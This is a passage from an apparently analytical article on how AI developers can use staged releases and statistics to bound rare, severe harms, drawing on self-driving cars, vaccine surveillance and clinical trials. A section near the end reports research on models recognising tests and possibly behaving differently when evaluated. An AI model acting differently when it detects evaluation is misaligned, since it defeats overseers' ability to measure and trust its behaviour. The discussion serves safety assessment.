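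A developer can also set how long a stage lasts. In the game-theoretic model of *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), the developer commits to a window whose best length increases with the jump in capability and decreases as the losses from delay grow. Time can matter even if the log stays empty, because people can use it to repair weaknesses that the new system could exploit.

Staging can still provide early warning if disasters have milder precursors. Koopman and Wagner argue that when near misses are much more common than losses, monitoring near misses and correcting their causes can build confidence faster than losses occur. An AI developer could count blocked attempts to send a payment, or requests for help with malware that got past one safeguard but not the next. If there were 100 such events for every serious harm, the developer would have a reasonable chance of seeing some during a small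 stage. But it would have to justify that ratio without any data on serious harms.

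## Can a staged release gather enough data to rule out rare, severe harm?

A staged release can gather far more data than any test before it, but it needs more data to rule out rarer harms. If a developer observes n independent sessions without harm, the highest harm rate consistent with that record at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. This bound, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 2.996/n. It generalizes the earlier calculation that a tolerance of one harm per 10,000 sessions requires about 30,000 sessions without harm. A tolerance of one per million requires about 3 million.

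A popular service can log 3 million sessions in days, so getting enough sessions is often a problem only in the early stages. The harm caused while collecting the data is harder to avoid. A system exactly at the tolerance causes three harms on average over the number of sessions needed to rule out a higher rate, whether the tolerance is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. That is acceptable when the harm is a wrong refund but not when it is a death.

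### What a clean record is worth

Kaur calculates how far a clean record should change a decision maker's mind. Suppose a system is either dangerous, with harm rate p, or acceptable, with half that rate. The likelihood ratio of n trials without harm is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n,

which is the probability of a clean record from the dangerous system divided by its probability from the acceptable one. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is dangerous by Λ gives the posterior odds, so a ratio near 1 means that the record has taught the developer almost nothing.

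How low the ratio must be depends on what is at stake. If deploying the dangerous system is L times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds of danger are O, the developer should deploy only if Λ is at most τ = 1/(L × O). The number of clean trials required is then

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)], or roughly −2 ln τ / p.

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01. The third column of the table gives the resulting numbers.

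| Harm rate of the dangerous system | Clean trials to rule it out at 95% confidence | Clean trials for τ = 0.01 (Kaur's formula) | Chance that it gets through 30,000 sessions without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 | almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 | almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 9.2 million | 97% |

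As the last column shows, a pilot with no incidents provides little evidence about very rare harm, because the dangerous system and the acceptable one would both probably have logged none.

Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the practical limit for a benchmark, and the largest of the eight public test suites in the paper has 2,100. A staged release can collect well over 100,000 sessions, all of them real requests. A clean result on test prompts gives an upper bound on harm in deployment only if the prompts resemble real use.

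The formulas assume independent trials, but sessions from the same person tend to be alike. The usual correction divides the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, a pilot of 30,000 sessions provides about as much information as 8,800 independent ones.

Whether a clean record outweighs one observed failure depends on how many harms a dangerous system would be expected to cause during the test. Under Kaur's assumptions, the two carry equal weight when that number is about 0.7, which for a benchmark of 520 prompts means a harm rate of one in 750. If the harm rate is one in 100,000, a clean run of 520 prompts lowers the odds that the system is dangerous by about a quarter of 1 percent, while a single harm nearly doubles them.

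At a rate of one in 100, the clean run is the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4. The dangerous system would be expected to produce about five harms and the acceptable system two or three, so even seeing just one harm is evidence of safety. In a small pilot watching for a rare, severe harm, the expected number of harms is far below 0.7, and the developer should give the first confirmed case much more weight than all the clean sessions before it.

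Actively looking for harm can be much more efficient than waiting for it. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke harmful output, that would succeed 90 percent of the time against a dangerous system and 10 percent against an acceptable one. One failed campaign would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. Those success rates are illustrative. To measure the rate against dangerous systems, a developer would have to run the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability. A failed campaign provides no evidence if it would succeed equally often against both kinds of system.

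### Self-driving cars after 271 million miles

Developers of autonomous vehicles have already collected the kind of data that an AI developer would need. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that these cars would have to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. The benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car was at least that safe would take 275 million miles without a death (three divided by the death rate), a figure quoted in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016).

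By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. That nearly matches RAND's figure, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and even a fleet five times as safe as the human benchmark would have a 45 percent chance of being involved in at least one death over that distance. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

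In that combined category, Waymo already reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 55 fewer crashes. These figures imply about 3 crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With 3 observed crashes, the 95 percent upper bound on the expected number is 7.8, so Waymo's true rate is probably below 14 percent of the human rate. In a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo drove about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

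The results have limits that an AI developer's log would also have. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them by release would reduce statistical power. The total therefore describes the programme's history better than it describes the current version.

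A good overall record can also hide a fault that matters only in one situation. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation the next month, and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

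Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix illegal school bus passing and had updated them all by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district recorded five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The recall covered software released from 20 August onwards, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. That start date suggests that an update introduced the fault. A second recall followed in May 2026, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

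A self-driving car can pass many stopped school buses before a child steps into the road, so this fault can be very dangerous even while the injury count is zero. A developer therefore needs to log near misses and give outsiders a way to report what they see.

Before releasing new software, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough. It uses crash statistics only later, to check that process. This raises the question of how much a developer can rely on evidence gathered before release.

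### Starting from the prior beliefs one can defend

A prior can bring that evidence into the calculation, but nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for the probability of a harm that has never occurred. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the worst prior consistent with them. Confidence bootstrapping, described in the last section, is one application.

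Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply the method to RAND's problem. Their assessor is 90 percent confident, before any driving on public roads, that a car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. The calculation for a record without deaths has three steps:

1. The worst prior puts 90 percent of the probability on a car exactly 100 times as safe as a human driver, the least that the stated belief allows.
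2. It puts the other 10 percent on a car only just worse than a human driver. A much worse car would have revealed itself sooner.
3. The prior odds in favour of the safe car are 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. With p as the human death rate per mile and ε as the safe car's, n clean miles multiply the odds by about e^((p − ε)n), so n must be at least ln(19/9)/(p − ε), or 69 million miles.

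With only 10 percent prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. RAND's 275 million lies between the two.

The same formula works for an AI release. Suppose the tolerance is one harm per 10,000 sessions. If the developer can justify 90 percent confidence that the rate is at most one per million, it needs about 7,500 clean sessions instead of 30,000. With 10 percent confidence, it needs about 52,000. Strong earlier evidence reduces the requirement to a quarter, but a tolerance ten times stricter still requires ten times as many sessions.

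One death changes the worst-case prior. The safe car in that prior becomes one that almost never kills anyone, so the death is evidence that the car being tested is the unsafe one. After one death, Zhao and colleagues' assessor needs 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, whereas a flat prior would require 1.15 billion.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of this work, adds two warnings. First, if the assessor's only prior belief is that the car probably meets a certain safety goal, no amount of incident-free driving can support a claim stricter than that goal. Second, the worst-case prior for one question can be too optimistic for another. The calculation above assumes that an unsafe car is barely worse than a human driver. That is the worst case for deciding whether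 the car is safe, but not for estimating expected deaths, because an unsafe car might be 100 times worse.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much such doubt matters in early use. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, but accepts that if this is wrong, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The worst-case probability of failure at the next use is

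0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³,

or about one in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt. A developer that improved the claim to one failure in a trillion uses would leave this figure almost unchanged, whereas halving the doubt would halve it. Experience reduces the risk only slowly. In another example, with 80 percent confidence in a rate of one in 100,000, it takes 1,000 uses without failure to bring the worst-case estimate down to one in 10,000. This supports a small first stage even for a system with an excellent safety case.

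### When the log leaves out the kind of failure

Choosing the worst prior does not protect an assessor whose data lack important details. Salako and Muhammad study a car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Their assessor is 90 percent confident in advance that at most about one decision in 9 billion is wrong, and wants 95 percent confidence in a looser bound.

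Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the log can distinguish the two types of failure. Suppose the monitor fails once after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. If the log records which type of failure it was, the assessor may need about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence. That is about 1,000 times as many as the assessor would calculate from a log that records only that a failure occurred.

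This is because a monitor can be good overall while almost never making one type of error. Under the worst prior, a good monitor would hardly ever miss a danger, so a miss is strong evidence that this one is bad. The 10 trillion figure holds only if the assessor can set at least a tiny minimum rate for each type of failure. Without that minimum, a good monitor might never miss a danger, and no amount of success after a miss could restore the assessor's confidence.

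When a log does not record failure types, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible division of the failures into types and accepting the lowest confidence. An AI developer with four unlabelled incidents would have to include the possibility that all four were of the most serious type.

They also examine the assumption that decisions are independent. If the assessor doubts it at all, confidence rises at first as the clean record grows but eventually falls towards zero, because an extremely long run without failure begins to suggest that conditions were easy enough for even a poor monitor to do well.

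### A vaccine that passed its trial

Medical researchers learned from failures such as thalidomide that finding no harm in a small trial does not prove a drug is safe. Even a large trial can miss a rare harm, as happened with Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA authorised the vaccine in February 2021 after a main trial of about 44,000 adults, half of whom received it.

On 13 April, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause. More than 6.8 million people in the United States had received the vaccine, and six women had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain and low platelet counts. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By then they had confirmed 15 cases of the clotting syndrome among nearly 8 million doses. The rate was 7 cases per million doses in women under 50 and 0.9 per million in older women.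 In May 2022, after 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another one.

The final rate was about 3.2 cases per million doses. At that rate, a trial with 22,000 vaccinated people has a 93 percent chance of producing no cases. A trial would need more than 900,000 vaccinated people to have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one.

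A vaccinated man of 25 in the trial did develop a clot of this kind. Johnson & Johnson paused the trial in October 2020, then resumed it after finding no clear cause. By Kaur's reasoning, that one case deserved more weight than the thousands of vaccinated people who had no clot. It was still too little evidence to establish a cause, but regulators could have used it to decide what to watch for. An AI developer should likewise include any unexplained serious incident from one stage in the monitoring plan for the next.

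The condition was also unusual enough for six cases to stand out among millions of people. If the vaccine had caused six ordinary heart attacks instead, nobody would have noticed. Many harms from AI systems, such as fraud or bad medical decisions, are also common without AI, so a few extra cases would be hard to detect.

### Surveillance after approval

Doctors and others voluntarily reported the first six cases. Such reports can reveal a harm that nobody expected, but many cases go unreported, so the reports give only a rough idea of the rate. To monitor harms chosen in advance, the CDC also works with healthcare organisations in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, whose medical records show who received a vaccine and who later fell ill. Analysts compare the number of cases with the number expected if the vaccine had no effect, and repeat the comparison as often as weekly.

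To keep these repeated looks from inflating the false alarm rate, analysts often use the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed for this purpose. If μ is the expected number of cases so far and c the observed number, the test statistic, whenever c is greater than μ, is

c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ).

The test statistic is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio that compares the best-fitting increased rate with the expected rate, so the analysts don't have to guess in advance how large an increase might be. They raise an alarm when the statistic reaches a critical value. They choose that value to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole planned period at a level such as 5 percent.

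An AI developer could use the same test as a halting boundary after general release. Suppose it tolerates one severe harm per million sessions and plans to monitor the first million. The critical value is then 2.85, and the alarm sounds if the first harm occurs within about 21,700 sessions, the second within 195,000, the third within 504,000 or the fourth within 904,000. A system that causes harm at exactly the tolerated rate has a 5 percent chance of triggering the alarm. A system with ten times that rate has a 61 percent chance of triggering it within 195,000 sessions and a 90 percent chance within 504,000.

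The developer could accept more false alarms to get earlier warnings, but finding cases of harm would be harder than choosing the threshold. The Vaccine Safety Datalink can count illnesses because patients go to a doctor, whose records identify the vaccine, but no such record exists for people harmed by someone else's use of an AI system.

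## What happens to the error rates when users, uses or conditions change?

The error rates so far assume that every session has the same small chance of harm. If that chance changes over time, which statisticians call non-stationarity, earlier sessions reflect a different level of risk from later ones. A wider release is likely to change the chance of harm, because expansion is meant to bring in people who have not used the system before.

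The 5 percent limit on false expansion depends on four assumptions about the data:

- The harm rate stays constant while the sessions accumulate.
- Harms occur independently, so one harm does not make another more likely.
- The developer knows how each session turned out by the time of the look.
- The people and tasks in the next stage resemble those in the last one.

### A pilot whose users are safer than the public

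This example again uses a tolerance of one harm per 10,000 sessions, the flat prior and a threshold of 0.95. The pilot users are staff and invited customers with routine tasks, and the system causes one harm per 50,000 of their sessions, a fifth of the tolerated rate. Members of the public try riskier things, and the system causes three harms per 10,000 of their sessions.

The developer can expand at the first look if the first 30,000 sessions produce no harms. Pilot users would produce an average of 0.6 harms in that many sessions, so the chance of none is e^(−0.6), or 55 percent. If the developer had drawn the pilot users from the public, the average would have been nine harms, and the chance of none about 1 in 8,000.

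A stricter threshold hardly helps, because the data accurately measure the harm rate only for the people they came from. Even with a threshold of 0.99, a system with the pilot's harm rate passes 79 percent of the time over all three looks.

Suppose the system passes at the first look, and the developer adds the public's sessions to the same record. After x harms in a further s × 10,000 sessions, the posterior is Gamma(1 + x, 3 + s). The probability that the harm rate is below the tolerance starts at 0.95. It falls below one half if the third harm comes within 6,700 sessions of the expansion, the fourth within 16,700 or the fifth within 26,700. If the public's sessions produce three harms per 10,000 on average, the median wait for that fall is 11,600 sessions, and the third or fourth harm triggers it three times out of four. After 12,000 sessions, the probability would be 0.60 with three harms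 and 0.41 with four.

The halting boundary is even slower if it uses the pooled record. Its threshold of 0.80 is then met only if there are six harms within 7,300 sessions of the expansion, seven within 15,800, eight within 24,300 or nine within 32,800. If harms occur at their average rate, the release halts at the ninth harm, about 30,000 sessions after the expansion. With a fresh count, it would halt at the third harm, after about 10,000 sessions.

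### Keeping, discounting or discarding the old data

The developer can give the pilot data less weight once the new users arrive. The table shows what happens if the developer counts all, half or a third of the pilot's clean sessions.

| Clean pilot sessions kept | Probability of safety just after expansion | Median sessions until it falls below half, if the rate rises to 3 per 10,000 | Chance it falls below half within 30,000 sessions, if the rate stays at 1 per 50,000 |
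|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.95 | 11,600 | about 0.1% |
| 15,000 | 0.78 | 4,000 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 2,300 | 14.5% |

Keeping 10,000 sessions gives the same posterior as starting again from the halting boundary's Gamma(1, 1) prior. It detects the change five times sooner than full pooling, but about one time in seven it casts doubt on a system that has not become worse.

Discarding all the earlier data and returning to the flat prior requires more new evidence. The probability that the system is safe drops to zero, and the developer needs another 30,000 clean sessions to regain the permission it has just used. If the developer started again at each of three stages with the calibrated threshold of 0.975, a system whose failure rate is a fifth of the tolerated rate would pass each stage 85 percent of the time, but would pass all three only 61 percent of the time.

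Some teams may prefer to reduce the weight of old sessions gradually, for example by halving it after every h sessions. The total weight of a clean record then cannot exceed h/ln 2, or about 1.44h. If h is below 20,800, the record can never be worth 30,000 sessions, so the system can never pass, however safe it is.

The old data are therefore more useful for deciding whether to start a stage than whether to halt it. A developer can use the pilot to justify the expansion, then apply the halting boundary to the new stage's sessions alone. This produces more false alarms, but they are tolerable if the first response is a review, and a larger stage soon collects enough sessions to show whether an alarm was false.

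None of this prevents the original mistake, but the developer can do so by requiring a margin in advance. If it can argue that the public's harm rate will be at most three times the pilot's, it has to show that the pilot's rate is below a third of the tolerance, which takes 90,000 clean sessions. In the example the factor is 15, so the requirement would be 450,000 clean sessions. The pilot users would be expected to cause nine harms in that many sessions, so the system would almost certainly fail, which is the correct result.

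It is cheaper to invite a random sample of the people the next stage will reach. This works when those people are already customers, but less well when the system's new abilities will attract people who aren't on any list.

### What trial statisticians know about time trends

The mix of patients in long trials changes too. Villar, Bowden and Wason cite a lung cancer trial that recruited from 2006 to 2009 and enrolled more smokers towards the end. Such a change does little damage in an ordinary randomised trial, because both groups change together. It does more damage under response-adaptive randomisation, which assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better.

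Suppose treatments A and B are identical, and 45 percent of early patients recover, compared with 60 percent of later ones. The first 100 patients are split evenly between the treatments, A happens to do slightly better, and 90 of the next 100 get A. A's recovery rate will average about 55 percent and B's about 48 percent, because most of A's patients came late.

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response adaptive designs for binary responses*, measured how often a changing mix of patients produces a false success. They simulated trials of 200 patients in which the share with a favourable biomarker rose from 50 to 95 percent. Patients with the biomarker had a 60 percent chance of success and the others had a 30 percent chance, whatever treatment they received.

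| Method of allocation | Type I error, two arms | Type I error, three arms |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| The same, with the control group's share protected | not applicable | 4.8% |

Thompson sampling allocates patients according to the posterior probability that each treatment is best. The Gittins index rule also accounts for patients still to come. In the two-arm trial without a trend, the error rate was 7.3 percent under Thompson sampling and 5.0 percent under the Gittins rule. Drift therefore explains only part of the excess error under Thompson sampling, but nearly all of it under the Gittins rule.

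One remedy is a re-randomisation test, which compares the result with what the same allocation rule would have produced from the same outcomes if the treatment made no difference. It held the error rate between 4.4 and 4.8 percent under every trend that Villar and colleagues tried. But without a trend it had 61 percent power, against 81 percent for the standard test. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) reports that a stratified analysis, which analyses the data stage by stage, can also remove the inflation in the error rate.

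A staged release creates the same problem without any adaptive algorithm, because the new version's share of traffic grows while conditions change. Suppose a service handles 100,000 sessions a week and two versions are equally safe. In the first week, both cause 3 harms per 10,000 sessions, and the new version gets 5 percent of the traffic. By the second week, an outside wave of abuse has passed, both cause 0.2 harms per 10,000 sessions, and the new version gets half the traffic. Pooled over the two weeks, the new version averages 0.45 harms per 10,000 sessions and the old one 2.03. The new version looks more than four times as safe only because most of its sessions came in the safer second week. Comparing the versions within each week would show no difference.

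Villar and colleagues consider the inflation in error rates a serious concern only when the outcome probability changes by more than 25 percent. That is a large change for a disease but not for a harm rate, which can change several-fold.

### Comparing with users from an earlier period

A developer that launches a new version may have millions of logged sessions from the old one and will be tempted to use them as the comparison group. Trial statisticians have studied the same problem in platform trials, where new treatments are added to a running trial and share its control group. Concurrent controls are patients who joined the control group when they could have been assigned the new treatment instead, and non-concurrent controls are those who joined earlier.

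Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analyse the simplest case. Treatment 1 and the control run through both periods, and treatment 2 joins in the second. Their model estimates the control group's result in the second period as

(1 − ρ) C₂ + ρ [C₁ + (A₂ − A₁)],

where C₁ and C₂ are the control group's average results in the two periods, A₁ and A₂ are those of treatment 1, and ρ is the weight given to the older controls. The bracket takes the old control result and adds the change that treatment 1's patients showed between the periods. If treatment 1 and the control group have the same number of patients in each period, ρ is 0.25, and the variance of the estimate falls by a quarter.

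This works if the trend is the same in every group on the scale the model uses. If the control group improves by 0.1 between periods and treatment 1 doesn't improve, the estimated control result is too low by 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025, so treatment 2 looks better than it is. In simulations with a nominal error rate of 2.5 percent, differing trends raised the actual rate above 5 percent for continuous outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, it exceeded 10 percent in some cases where treatment 1 was harmful.

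Giving treatment 1 its own trend in the model restores the error rate, but the older controls then receive no weight in the estimate. *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) likewise finds that a model that keeps its error rate when trends differ loses the gain in power. The old data therefore help only under some assumption about how conditions changed.

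Early results from interim looks can decide when a treatment leaves the trial, and hence where one period ends and the next begins. Bofill Roig and colleagues warn that this can itself bias the estimates and raise the error rate. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) describes a Bayesian compromise that uses the older controls to form a prior for the current control group and allows for differences between periods. A developer could treat an old version's log in the same way, giving it less weight the more its harm rate has varied from month to month.

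### Why simultaneous randomisation is only a partial answer

Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions at the same time keeps the comparison fair when conditions change for both. But the result can still change, because the difference between the versions can depend on who is using them.

Suppose the new version halves the harm rate on everyday requests, from 0.4 to 0.2 per 10,000 sessions, but raises it on long autonomous tasks from 2 to 3. If long tasks make up 10 percent of sessions, the new version causes 0.48 harms per 10,000 sessions and the old one 0.56. If they make up half, the new version causes 1.6 and the old one 1.2. Even a perfectly randomised pilot with 10 percent long tasks would therefore support an expansion that increases harm when their share rises to half.

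The trial of molnupiravir, a pill for early COVID-19, may be a medical example. At its interim analysis, 28 of 385 patients on the drug had gone to hospital or died, compared with 53 of 377 on placebo, a reduction of about 48 percent. The monitoring board recommended stopping for success. The trial had by then recruited about 90 percent of its planned patients, so *Making Statistical Sense of the Molnupiravir MOVe-OUT Clinical Trial* (Thorlund, Sheldrick and colleagues, 2022) could examine those who came after the interim analysis. Among them, 20 of 324 patients on the drug and 15 of 322 on placebo went to hospital or died. Over the whole trial, the reduction was about 30 percent.

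Randomisation dealt with the fall in the placebo group's risk, from 14.1 to 4.7 percent, because the drug group faced the same conditions, but it did not deal with the loss of the drug's apparent benefit. *Current Effective Therapeutics in Management of COVID-19* attributes the difference between the trial's two halves partly to new variants of the virus, and *The pill of recovery; Molnupiravir for treatment of COVID-19 patients* points to differences in patients' viral load at the start. Chance is a third possible explanation. Thorlund and colleagues calculate a probability below 1 percent that chance alone would produce so large a difference, but this somewhat overstates the case against chance, because a trial that stops for success tends to have had a lucky first half.

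Whatever the cause, the later patients better represented the people who would take the drug next. When results cross an expansion boundary, an AI developer should likewise keep the randomised comparison running into the next stage, and analyse data from the newest users separately before combining them with the rest.

### Evidence from AI systems in use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four releases of the company's GPT-5 series. For a typical kind, the rate varied more within a release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes came between releases. The researchers caution that adjustments during a release, such as new system prompts, contributed to the variation within releases. A developer monitoring these rates could not assume that they stay constant, even between planned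 updates.

The same work shows how far a forecast from testing can be from the real rate. The researchers had the new model write the next reply in conversations from an earlier release, and used the results to forecast its behaviour in public use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst was for a mild fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Per 10,000 replies, that is 0.17 against 3.5, almost the same jump as in the example of the pilot and the public, but the cause was different. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the live product. With a faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

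Changes in use can be slower and harder to explain. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions. The share with moderate or severe potential to do this rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

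Part of the rise came from a growing share of conversations on sensitive subjects such as relationships. But the rate also rose within those subjects, so a developer that adjusted only for the mix of topics would have missed some of the change. Sharma and colleagues could not separate the effects of new models, different users and growing trust. The people who leave ratings may also have changed, in which case some of the trend would reflect who left ratings and not a change in use as a whole.

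Conditions can also change within the developer's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers that summer. One began on 5 August, when 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a different purpose. On 29 August a routine change in how the company balanced its traffic sent many more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of requests to the model. On Amazon's platform the share never exceeded 0.18 percent.

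These faults reduced quality, and the report does not say that they caused harm. But suppose misrouted sessions caused harm at a rate of 20 per 10,000 and normal sessions at 0.2 per 10,000. The overall rate would have been about 0.36 per 10,000 in early August, well within the tolerance, and 3.4 in the worst hour. Pooling the month's data would have hidden most of that rise.

Anthropic used the kinds of safeguards a staged release relies on, including benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials of changes on small groups. It says the evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Reports differed between platforms and pointed to no single cause, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not initially link them to the traffic change. A developer that uses a stopping boundary should therefore log which servers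 and settings handled each session, and treat a change in routing as a possible break in the data.

### When a system can tell a test from real use

Tests before release can also give misleading results because models can recognise them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a copy of GPT-5.2 read records of the model's behaviour and judged whether each came from a test. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Tests were often recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people informally trying out the model.

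A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But in alignment tests, the model's written reasoning included the thought that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in real use, and the researchers' monitors more often judged that this thought had influenced its decisions.

More testing does not solve this problem. Kaur points out that if a model follows one strategy whenever it detects a test, no number of tests can reveal more than that strategy does. A thousand clean results might then be little better evidence than a few. Replaying real conversations helps, since recognition rates in OpenAI's simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Sessions from actual users are better evidence for the expansion boundary, and a developer that builds its prior from test results should give that prior a small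 weight.

### Harms that arrive in clusters

Suppose a system's harm rate is exactly at the tolerance of one per 10,000 sessions, but the harms come in bursts of five. Bursts then occur only once per 50,000 sessions on average, and the chance of a clean record over 30,000 sessions is 55 percent instead of 5 percent. This is the same error as in the example of the pilot and the public, even though the average rate has not changed. To bring the chance back to 5 percent, the developer would have to require about 150,000 clean sessions.

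*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software fails in bursts. Inputs that cause failure tend to be close together, so a user who enters one may soon enter others. A first failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely. Conditions can also become steadily more stressful, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. AI systems can fail in bursts for similar reasons. A model can build on its own earlier mistake in a long conversation, and a trick for evading a safeguard can spread through a forum in an afternoon. Errors from Anthropic's routing fault were also clustered, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too.

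They describe such bursts with a model in which the chance of failure depends on what happened last time. Let x be the overall failure rate and Λ the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability that a failure follows a success must then be

x(1 − Λ)/(1 − x).

If x is one in 10,000 and Λ is 0.8, bursts average five failures, and a new one begins about once in 50,000 sessions. If failures are independent, Λ equals x and the formula reduces to x.

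In their analysis, a record with some failures can occasionally justify more confidence than a clean one. Isolated failures are evidence that the system does not fail in long bursts, whereas a clean record may only mean that the first burst has not happened yet.

Clusters also trigger false halts. If harms are independent, a system with a harm rate one-fifth of the tolerance has less than a 1 percent chance of crossing the halting boundary in 63,000 sessions. If its harms come in bursts of five, the chance is about 12 percent, because a single burst in the first 29,000 sessions is enough to cross the boundary. Halting may be the right response to five injuries with one cause, but a single burst is weak evidence about the average rate.

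A developer can reduce the problem by counting incidents with a common cause as one incident, provided it restates the tolerance in the same terms and separately limits how bad one incident may be. It can also collect its sessions from many users over several weeks, because a rare burst of incidents could fall entirely outside thirty thousand sessions collected from a hundred people in one afternoon.

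### Outcomes that arrive late

A change in the harm rate does much more damage when harms take time to surface. Suppose the expanded release handles 10,000 sessions a day at three harms per 10,000, and each harm is equally likely to surface at any time in the following 30 days. Suppose also that the pilot's 30,000 clean sessions stay in the record and that harms arrive at their average pace.

| How the developer counts | Days until the probability of safety falls below half | Harms caused by then |
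|---|---|---|
| Harms known at once | 1.2 | 3 or 4 |
| Late harms, with recent sessions counted in part | 8.4 | 25 |
| Late harms, with every session counted as harmless when it ends | 22 | 66 |

The middle row uses the partial counting that Martens and colleagues proposed for patients still under observation. This keeps the estimate accurate but doesn't make harms surface sooner. The method in the last row is slow and also misleading. On day 10, the developer would know of about five harms in 130,000 sessions and would calculate a 99 percent probability that the harm rate was below the tolerance. In fact, the system would already have caused about 30 harms, at three times the tolerated rate.

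*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait for outcomes the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make, and in medicine it can last years. Meanwhile, companies often watch for changes in the inputs, which are available immediately.

Solozobov tested that approach on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The monitoring caught every change that altered the mix of transactions, but missed changes in which the transactions looked the same and a different set of them was fraudulent. No method that uses only inputs can detect such a change, because the inputs stay the same.

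The equivalent for an AI system would be users who ask the same medical questions as before but now trust the answers enough to skip the doctor. The harm rate would rise, but the requests and replies in the log would look the same. To notice the rise, the developer would have to ask a sample of users what happened to them afterwards.

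## What happens when the AI system itself is updated between looks?

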